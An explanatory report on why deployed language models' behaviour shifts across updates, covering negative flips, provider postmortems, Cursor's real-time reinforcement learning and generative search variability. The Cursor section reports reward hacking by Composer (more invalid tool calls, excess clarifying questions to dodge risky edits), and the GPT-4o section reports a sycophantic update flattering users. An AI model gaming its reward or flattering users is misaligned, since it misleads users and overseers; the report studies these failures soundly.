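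These models are now far out of date, and the study covers only one pair of snapshots for each, which is not enough to estimate how much a typical update in 2026 will change behaviour. The study shows that scores can move by tens of points when a model's formatting or default guess changes, which is a reason to look at individual answers before concluding that a model has become better or worse.

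### Negative flips

Even a genuine improvement in the average can make a product worse for some of its users. A negative flip is a test item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose a company tests both versions on 1,000 items. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 840, but 60 of the old version's correct answers are now wrong:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
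|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The update corrected 100 wrong answers and made 60 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 40. The negative flip rate is 6% of all items, or 7.5% of the items the old version got right. You can't work out either figure from the two accuracy scores. A rise from 800 to 840 correct answers could include anywhere from 0 to 160 negative flips. There would be 0 if the new version corrected 40 answers and got no new ones wrong, and 160 if all of its mistakes were new.

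New mistakes can do more damage than old ones because people have adapted to the old ones. If the items are invoices and the old version often misread handwritten ones, the accounts department will have learned to check those. If the 60 new mistakes fall on printed invoices, which nobody checks, the department will let more errors through even though the update raised accuracy by four percentage points.

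Some answers flip even between runs of the same version. A company that compares one run of each version could mistake these flips for effects of the update, so it also needs to compare repeated runs of the old version.

Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison for GPT-3.5 on 1,506 opinion-poll questions. Between the March and June versions, 27% of its answers changed. When they ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the change came from the update. These changes are not negative flips, because opinion questions have no correct answers, but the same check works for any test.

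Their medical results give a rough idea of how common negative flips can be. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, and 12.2% of its answers changed. If *n* is the share of questions with negative flips and *p* the share that went from wrong to right, then

*n* − *p* = 4.2% and *n* + *p* ≤ 12.2%

The second line is an inequality because some answers may have changed from one wrong option to another. Together, the two lines put *n* between 4.2% and 8.2% of all questions. The range is much wider for GPT-3.5. Its accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed, so negative flips could make up anywhere from 0.8% to 14.4% of questions. The model could therefore have made new mistakes on up to one question in seven, even though its score barely changed. Some of these changes may again be ordinary variation between runs.

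Negative flips also occurred where accuracy improved. On a set of 467 visual puzzles, GPT-4's score rose by about two points between March and June, but the June version failed some puzzles that the March version had solved.

Developers can sometimes remove flips without changing the model. In the code test, the number of GPT-4's programs that passed fell from 26 to 5 out of 50, so there were at least 21 negative flips. After the researchers removed the text around the code, 35 of the June programs passed and 15 failed, so at most 15 earlier successes can have become failures. A filter of a few lines therefore removed at least six negative flips, and possibly all of them. Such a filter can't help when the program itself is wrong. The developer then has to change the prompt, send the affected requests to the old version while the provider still serves it, or accept the new mistakes.

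### What companies report after replacing a model

In October 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents said their company had, within the past 12 months, replaced the model in an application that customers or employees already relied on, while keeping the rest of the application.

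Of the respondents whose companies had made such a swap, 55% said the new model performed at least as well as the old one. The other 45%, about 21% of all respondents, said either that performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or that the company went back to the original model. Even successful swaps could take a lot of work. Among companies that replaced a model, 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering beyond the change itself, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% described the effort as close to changing a setting.

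These figures can't show how often a provider's update makes a product worse. The question covered any replacement, so the answers may mix upgrades to a newer version with moves to another provider or a cheaper model. VentureBeat did not ask why companies had switched, whether the new model cost less or which parts of the application they had to rework. The 45% also combines two different outcomes, since a company that adjusts a few prompts and keeps the new model has fared better than one that abandons it. The survey relied on respondents' own judgments of performance rather than a common test.

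The samples in this series have also been small. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that the June survey on managing AI agents had 101 self-selected respondents. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 162 companies named a main platform for their agents in August. If the October survey also had 162 respondents, about 76 of them would have reported a swap, and the 45% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. That margin assumes a random sample, but people who have struggled with a replacement may be either more or less willing than others to answer questions about it.

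The survey is better evidence that replacing a model often takes real work, and engineers' accounts help explain why. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and that a new one may act differently. He said executives often assume a newer model will give better results, and are often wrong. PayPal also found that fine-tuning, the extra training it had given one model, did not carry over to the next. Its head of AI product, Ren Zhang, said the company now does less fine-tuning, partly for this reason.

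Kus also said that among today's leading models, the choice of harness probably affects results more than the choice of model. A provider can therefore change a product substantially without updating the model.

### Same weights, different product

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product. All three belong to the configuration *c* in the formula *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*, *c*, *e*, *u*). The model weights were not the cause, and developers who called the same models directly through the API were unaffected.

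The first change was a deliberate one to Claude Code's effort setting, which determines how long the model reasons before it acts. In high mode, Opus 4.6 occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium and explained the decision in a message inside the product. In its tests, medium effort had resulted in slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change.

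Anthropic says that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true of the models, but it is less reassuring about the product. The company knew that the new default would give somewhat weaker answers and judged the gain in speed worth it. It later called this "the wrong tradeoff".

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its own earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model can see why it made an edit. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a feature to make sessions cheaper to resume by deleting old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. For example, if the model had decided to leave a file alone because another program depended on it, it could lose that reason a few turns later and might then edit the file. Users saw forgetfulness,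 repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up their usage allowances faster, because the servers had to reprocess text they would otherwise have kept in temporary storage. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. The company wanted to restrain Opus 4.7, a wordy model it released the same day, but the instruction also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

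The 3% figure is a weak measure of how much users lost. It comes from one of several evaluations, and Anthropic's account gives neither the number of test items nor the variation between runs. When engineers examine many combinations of prompt lines and tests, a few will show a drop by chance, though chance is less likely here because both models showed the same drop. Users who switched to Opus 4.7 on its release day could not have separated the effect of the new instruction from that of the new weights, because they received both at the same time.

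### Why tests and staff missed the problems

The three changes affected different users at different times. From 26 March to 7 April, someone returning to an old session could be affected by both the lower default and the deletion bug, while someone starting a new one had only the lower default. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the changes was in force. The reports therefore looked like a general and inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

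Anthropic's evaluations had detected a slight loss of intelligence from the lower effort setting, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing because the original evaluations did not include the one that later showed the drop.

The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which a short automated test would not normally reproduce. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the product displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version, and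 that it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

### Faults in the servers

Anthropic had a similar episode the previous summer, but those faults were in the servers that ran the models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three overlapping bugs.

The longest-lasting problem began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic's system started sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers sharply increased the number of misdirected requests, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some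 people had repeated trouble while others had none.

A second bug arose on 25 August from a faulty setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in the middle of English answers.

The third bug was related to the rounding differences described earlier, but its effects were much worse. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens before drawing one. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. With certain batch sizes, the approximate method also returned completely wrong results, and the most probable token was sometimes missing from the list. If the model gave "Paris" a 95% probability as the capital of France, the server could remove "Paris" and choose from the remaining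 tokens. A workaround from December 2024 hid this fault until 26 August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then succeed in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

The table sets the two episodes side by side.

| Change | Main period | Models affected | Where it occurred |
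|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August – 4 September 2025; full repair by 18 September | Sonnet 4 | Servers |
| Unlikely characters in answers | 25 August – 2 September 2025 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Servers |
| Most probable token removed | Late August – 4 September 2025 for Haiku 3.5; until 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests | Servers |
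| Lower default effort | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 – 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Claude Code |

Where a fault occurs determines who can avoid it. In 2026, developers who called the API with their own harness avoided all three problems. In 2025, the API was affected too, so even developers who had pinned a snapshot could get worse answers from the same weights. Customers using the same model in the same week could also get answers of different quality depending on their supplier. On Amazon's cloud service, no more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers at the peak, and on Google's the share was below 0.0004%. The other two bugs did not affect either service.

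Anthropic's evaluations also failed to reveal the problem in 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's explanation that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", so an error partway through a task might not affect the final score. Averages also dilute faults that affect few requests. If misdirected requests had scored ten points lower than others, the overall score would have fallen by 0.08 points when they made up 0.8% of traffic, and by 1.6 points at the peak of 16%. Privacy rules further slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

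Some outsiders blamed inadequate testing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who noted an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. Such tests might have caught the vanishing token, but Anthropic's unit tests did not catch the deletion bug of 2026. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic also promised more sensitive evaluations, to run continuously on its live systems. Such evaluations could still miss the deletion bug if they called the model directly, because the bug was in Claude Code.

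User complaints helped Anthropic find the faults in both episodes, but users had much less information about which of their own results to distrust. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic reported in a status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that the routing bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with a greater impact from 29 August. It published the figure of 16% for the worst hour eight days later. Customers who had used Sonnet 4 to classify documents on 31 August, for instance, could not have known from the notice that up to one request in six had gone to the wrong server.

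## What happens when a deployed model keeps learning from its users?

Each update described so far was a separate event with a date, even if the provider announced it late. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, has cut the gap between updates to a few hours by training its model, Composer, on users' reactions. Composer writes and edits code on a user's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the method, which is reinforcement learning (RL) with scores that come from users' behaviour.

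Developers usually do this training before release, in simulated coding projects. They can simulate a computer very closely, but simulating a user is much harder. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models also sometimes detect the simulation and try tricks there that they don't use in real projects. Training on real use avoids both problems.

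### A new version every five hours

One cycle has six steps:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.
2. Software in the user's editor records how people respond to the model's work. Most responses arrive within an hour of a suggested edit.
3. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It keeps most details of the scoring secret.
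4. A training program calculates how to adjust all the weights and produces a new checkpoint.
5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant losses.
6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because this kind of training works best on data from the version of the model being adjusted, and feedback on last week's model is of little use for correcting today's. Real use also provides a weaker signal than simulation. In a simulation, a model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and the trainer compares the attempts. With a real user, the model makes only one attempt, so Cursor needs very large batches to average out the noise.

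Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

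Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions thus rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so almost all of the gain came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

### What an auditor would have to work with

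With a new checkpoint every five hours, a week of logs could span more than 30 versions of Composer. The real number may be lower, because five hours is the shortest interval that Cursor reports and checkpoints that fail testing never reach users. Tab took 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle, so a week of its logs could span 84 to 112 versions.

With so many versions, there is little evidence about any one of them. A customer who sends 200 requests a week would have about six per version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, the customer would need roughly 700 requests from each of two versions, and only Cursor has that much traffic.

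The customer may also not know which model replied. Cursor releases the new checkpoints through Auto, a setting that chooses the model for each request. In a forum thread, *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, the company declined to publish its routing thresholds and advised users who want predictability to pick a model by hand. Users who do so know the model's name, but if that name covers many checkpoints, they still don't know which weights produced the reply. The company also asked for request IDs so its staff could check how specific requests were routed, which suggests that it keeps at least some of the records an auditor would want. Those IDs may be unavailable to customers who have turned on Privacy Mode.

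Keeping every version would not be very expensive. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies Cursor's computing infrastructure, puts the full model at about one terabyte. One step of training changes so few weights that a file of the differences can be about 20 times smaller, and the receiving server can use it to rebuild the new model bit for bit. At that ratio, 34 versions would take up less than three terabytes instead of 34. Cursor uses the same system for its real-time updates. These use larger steps, so their files may be bigger, but storage is still a weak reason for losing a version.

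Even the named versions do not stay documented for long. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to Cursor's documentation, records that on 8 July the company removed its pages on Composer 1.5 and Composer 2.

### Did the model get better?

Cursor tested its real-time training of Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. Edits by the trained model remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%.

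These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't publish sample sizes or margins of error, or say whether the percentages are relative. If 10% of users' follow-ups expressed dissatisfaction before, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to about 9.7%. The results also measure user reactions, the same signal the model was training on. An edit can stay in the code because it is good or because nobody looked at it again. A separate check, such as the number of bugs that developers later traced to Composer's edits, would be more convincing.

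### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Reinforcement learning encourages any behaviour that earns reward, even if the designers did not want it. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Cursor found two cases of it in Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which the model reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. A failed attempt at a task could receive a negative reward, but an attempt with an invalid call received no reward, so training made invalid calls more common on tasks the model was likely to fail. Cursor corrected this by treating examples with invalid calls as negative examples. In its account, Cursor does not explain how its engineers noticed the problem.

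In the second case, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Tab's formula helps to show why this could increase its reward. Under that formula, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.05, so doing nothing scores better. Composer's reward is more complicated, but it also had no penalty for code the model didn't write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged the model from asking too many. Without a change, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

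Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates Cursor's account to March 2026, treats both cases as examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Jackson and colleagues concede that real-time training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, because the model can exploit every part of the live system. But they argue that cheating is also more likely to be caught, because real users with work to finish will object, and each complaint serves as a bug report, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. In their view, if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

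That condition is plausible for a broken tool call, which gives the user nothing, but much less plausible for a fault that users enjoy.

### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

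OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) added that the update had combined several changes, including newer data, better use of memory and an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

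A small example shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Say that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *a* and the main signal has the rest, the flattering reply wins when

0.6(1 − *a*) + 0.9*a* > 0.8(1 − *a*) + 0.5*a*

which is true whenever *a* is above one third. At a weight of 30% training favours honesty, and at 35% it favours flattery. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

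Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the favourable results, despite its testers' vague unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

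By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see a problem. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. During those days, users could have received answers from the old weights, the new weights, or the new weights with a revised prompt. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

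OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality issues, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and people reviewed each one before release, so this was not real-time training. The case still weakens Cursor's argument that users act as a check, because users' approval helped cause the fault and then helped the faulty update pass its tests. Users did help OpenAI discover the fault, but only after the full release, when it could look at feedback from far more people. On a five-hour cycle, OpenAI could have made about 20 more updates between the start of the rollout and the end of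 the rollback, each trained partly on reactions to a flattering model.

### Why teaching one thing can disturb another

OpenAI's attempt to give its model a more helpful personality also made it more sycophantic. Side effects like this are hard to avoid because a neural network uses the same weights for many tasks. Researchers use the term "catastrophic forgetting" for cases where training on new material damages abilities a model already had.

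Training a model on one request can change its answer to another, as a model with only two weights shows. The model multiplies each weight by a feature of the request and adds the results. Both weights start at 1. Request A has features (1, 1), so the model answers 2, which is correct. Request B has features (1, 0), so the model answers 1, but the correct answer is 3. Training on B alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because B's second feature is 0. The model now gets B right, but its answer to A has changed from 2 to 4.

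The model had room for both answers, since weights of 3 and −1 get both right. Training missed that solution because the data contained no examples of A. In general, one training step on B changes the answer to A by

Δ*y*_A = *η* · *error*_B · (*x*_A · *x*_B)

where *η* is the step size and *x*_A · *x*_B measures how far the two requests share features. Only requests with no overlap are safe. A large network follows the same rule approximately, with the sensitivity of each answer to the weights in place of the features. Mixing old examples into the new training data reduces the damage, but the developer has to know which old abilities to include.

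Some kinds of training cause less forgetting than others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared teaching models new tasks by imitation of supplied answers with teaching them by reinforcement learning on their own attempts. The two methods did about equally well on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved far more of the models' earlier abilities. Forgetting depended on how far training moved the model's distribution of answers on the new task, and reinforcement learning tended to move it less. This is mildly reassuring about Cursor's method, which also trains on the model's own recent outputs, but it does not show what happens after hundreds of successive updates, when small movements can add up.

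Researchers who study live learning now treat forgetting as one of the main problems. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn during use. Their goal is for agents to retain earlier abilities while making progress on future tasks. They point out that a deployed agent can try each situation only once, because nobody can reset the real world.

For Composer, some forgetting is acceptable. Cassano compares a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space, and he wants to use all of it for software engineering inside Cursor. Cursor loses nothing if the model gets worse at poetry, but a customer who uses Composer to draft a legal notice for a website could be affected by forgetting, and coding tests would not detect the decline.

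### Editing facts one at a time

An alternative to retraining is to change a single fact directly in the weights, for example when a company appoints a new chief executive. Many editing methods treat part of the network as a table. A list of numbers *k* represents the subject, and a grid of weights *W* turns it into another list, *Wk*, which carries the fact. To replace that with a new value *v*, the simplest method adds

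Δ*W* = (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

The subject *k* now gives exactly *v*. The output for any other subject *k*′ shifts in proportion to its overlap with *k*, as request A did in the two-weight example. One edit may do little harm, but with a thousand edits, each one slightly disturbs other subjects, and later edits can also damage earlier ones.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested model editing methods under realistic conditions in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. Single edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. The main reason for the gap was that earlier tests fed the model the correct answer as it wrote, so a wrong token could not affect the ones that followed. When edits were made one after another, the methods failed drastically after only 1,000. A busy news site could produce that many changed facts in a few weeks, so direct editing is not yet a practical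 way to keep a model up to date. Retrieval avoids this problem because it does not change the model's weights.

### Memory outside the weights

People often say an assistant has "learned" something about them even though its weights have not changed. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* distinguishes systems that store experience in memory from those that revise their own instructions and those that update their weights. The first two save text and give it to the model with later requests.

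Personal memory can cause one model to give two users different answers on the same day. If both ask for a dinner recipe and only one has the saved note "vegetarian", that user may get lentils while the other gets chicken. The note is part of the evidence *e*, and the weights *w* are the same for both users.

Variation caused by memory is much easier to investigate. An auditor can repeat the request with memory switched off, or copy one user's notes into a test account and see whether the same answer appears. A user can delete a wrong note, while removing the effect of one person's feedback from a model's weights is very hard. But tests on accounts without saved memories will miss problems that memory causes. OpenAI found that saved memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general increase.

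Cursor is exploring whether to tailor Composer to particular organisations by training it on their interactions. Two customers could then use different weights under the same model name, and an auditor could not find the difference by clearing saved memory.

### Are frequent updates worth it?

The main benefit is fast correction. A provider that ships every five hours can fix an unwanted behavior the day it appears, while users of a model with quarterly releases may have to work around it for months. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that deployed reinforcement learning systems should never stop learning. They reason that conditions keep changing after release, and that a system that cannot behave perfectly can keep adapting if it receives a reward signal. Programming fits this description well, since new software libraries appear constantly.

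Feedback loops are a serious problem because the model shapes the data it trains on. People who dislike the model may leave and stop giving feedback. As Cassano says of weak models, "users don't want to use it, they're not going to give us any feedback". If the users who want careful explanations leave, the remaining feedback will come from people who prefer short answers, and the model will move further towards short answers.

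Frequent releases also require more reliable tests. If each update had a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests missed, 33 updates a week would give a 28% chance of at least one such fault each week. Smaller updates are probably less dangerous than large ones, and the next checkpoint may remove the fault within hours. But small losses can build up. If each update lowers the model's score on some ability by a tenth of a point, no single comparison with the previous version will look alarming, but the score will be down 3.3 points after a week. A provider can catch this by also comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed older one.

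The problem is worse for outside evaluators, because a benchmark that takes a day to run would cover about five versions, and its score would describe a mixture no user ever had. All five versions would have been replaced by the time anyone published the score. Outsiders would also find it almost impossible to count negative flips.

The right balance between frequent updates and longer testing depends on how quickly and accurately users' reactions reveal mistakes. Programmers often find out within minutes that code doesn't run, so frequent updates make some sense for a coding tool. Someone who asks for advice about a marriage or an illness may be grateful for a bad answer for months. For models that give this kind of advice, the GPT-4o episode is a good reason to release updates less often and test them for longer.

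### Who else updates this often?

As of December 2026, Cursor is the only provider publicly known to have updated a widely used language model's weights every few hours. In their account of Tab, Jackson and colleagues wrote that most other providers release a new model only every few months. Some now release more often, including OpenAI, whose snapshots behind the chat-latest alias in May and June 2026 came 23 and 27 days apart. Cognition, a competing coding company, still releases named versions. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) introduced one in July.

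The online shopping company Shopify comes closer to Cursor's approach. ZenML describes a "flywheel" that captures experience from live use and uses it to update the weights of Shopify's own models, but doesn't say how often the updates happen.

Cursor may now update Composer less often. The five-hour figure dates from March 2026, and Cassano expected the interval to grow as Composer took on longer tasks, because users take longer to react to them. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on 30 November that the product had become Grok Build. Cursor's *Grok 4.6*, a help page published between those dates, says that Composer remains available for everyday coding.

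RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how to run a similar loop with open-source software, so other companies could copy the method without building everything themselves. The loop collects users' decisions to accept or reject code suggestions, updates the model, and uses an A/B test to decide whether to deploy the updated model.

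## How repeatable are answers that draw on the live web?

A model that reads the web before it replies can give a different answer even if its weights haven't changed. Services that search the web and write a single answer, usually with citations, are called generative search engines. The best known are ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Google also shows generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its ordinary search results. Changes to web pages probably affect answers a good deal over months, but researchers have also found large differences between answers given a few minutes apart, when hardly any of the pages can have changed.

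### From question to answer

Some AI search engines decide for each question whether to search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that does this. When they asked it for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, it never searched and got them all right. Google's AI Overviews used about six web pages per answer and got one capital wrong, by confusing the country of Georgia with the US state.

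Skipping the search is riskier when the facts are new. On 15 September 2025, the researchers ran the day's top 100 trending searches, including "ricky hatton cause of death". GPT-4o did not have the latest news about Hatton, a British former boxer, and reported that he was alive.

The wording of a query also affects whether Google shows an AI Overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that an Overview appeared for 13.7% of trending queries but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The outcome can also vary when the wording stays the same. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, cites an earlier test that found a 33% inconsistency rate in whether an Overview appeared.

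If the engine searches, it rewrites the question as one or more search queries. Chen and Koudas (2026) observed this step in *What Drives AI Citations?* by sending 651 questions about American home internet to OpenAI's and Google's models through their APIs. OpenAI's model wrote roughly four short queries per question. It kept 43% of the user's words, added the current year in 23% of the queries and added a brand the user had not mentioned in 28%. Two of its runs on the same day had almost no queries in common.

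A model update can change how an engine searches. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that the ChatGPT website sent to their browser. GPT-5.2 Instant made an average of 2.36 queries per answer, GPT-5.3 Instant 1.06 and GPT-5.5 Instant 1.45. Given a question in Chinese, GPT-5.2 nearly always searched in both Chinese and English, while the two later models searched only in English about two-thirds of the time. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 on fewer questions, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large probably isn't due to the sample. After such an update, a question in Chinese could get an answer based on websites from different countries.

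The queries return a ranked list of pages. In tests by Chen and Koudas, OpenAI's model consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first but 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th, so a page that drops a few places may no longer be cited. Outsiders can't reconstruct this list by running the same queries on Google, because 97% of the pages were missing from Google's top 50 results.

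The engine then must fetch the text of each page. The publisher may have edited the page since the last visit, the site may be down, or it may block automated visitors. When Chen and Koudas tried to download every page that the engines cited, they got usable text from only 63.2%.

The order in which a model reads the same pages can affect which ones it cites. Chen and Koudas gave models eight sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order. OpenAI's model cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Google's model cited a source 57–59% of the time in every position.

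Finally, the model composes the answer, using both the pages and what it learned in training. In one experiment, Chen and Koudas gave models fixed product descriptions with randomly assigned brand names, and the prompt said the names were random. With OpenAI's model, one description still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. Updating a model could therefore reorder its recommendations even if every web page stayed the same.

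Small differences at these steps compound. If each of the six steps independently had a 90% chance of going the same way twice, all six would match only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

### Two measures of overlap

Researchers often compare two answers by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items in both divided by the number of items in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If one answer recommends providers P, Q, R and S and another recommends R, S, T and U, they share two of the six providers named, so their Jaccard overlap is 2/6, or 0.33, even though half of each list is also in the other. For lists of equal length, a Jaccard overlap of 0.18 means that about 30% of each list is in the other, and 0.45 means about 62%.

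Jaccard overlap ignores order, which matters when people mostly notice the top of a list. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes it into account:

RBO = (1 − *p*) Σ *p*^(*d* − 1) *A*_*d*

Here *A*_*d* is the share of the first *d* items that appear in both lists, and *p* sets how quickly the weights fall. With *p* = 0.7, agreement on the first item counts for 30% of the score, agreement on the first two for 21%, on the first three for 14.7%, and so on. Two identical lists score 1. Swapping the first two items in one list lowers the score to 0.70, while swapping the second and third lowers it only to about 0.90. The Jaccard overlap stays at 1 in both cases.

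### Sixty thousand answers

In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) measured how much an engine's answers vary when it receives the same question many times within minutes. They chose 200 questions that an engine would plausibly answer with a list, 150 from existing collections and 50 they wrote themselves. The questions covered facts, health, science, products and local matters. Between 11 and 14 July 2026, they sent each question to each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, which produced 60,000 responses. They used the public websites without logging in, so personal history could not affect the answers.

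One question on one engine in one country makes up a cell. The researchers compared every pair of answers within each of the 1,200 cells:

| Engine | Average RBO | Average Jaccard overlap | Pairs with the same first item | Cells in which the first item changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.73 | 0.63 | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini | 0.68 | 0.60 | 66% | 74% |
| Perplexity | 0.67 | 0.57 | 66% | 81% |
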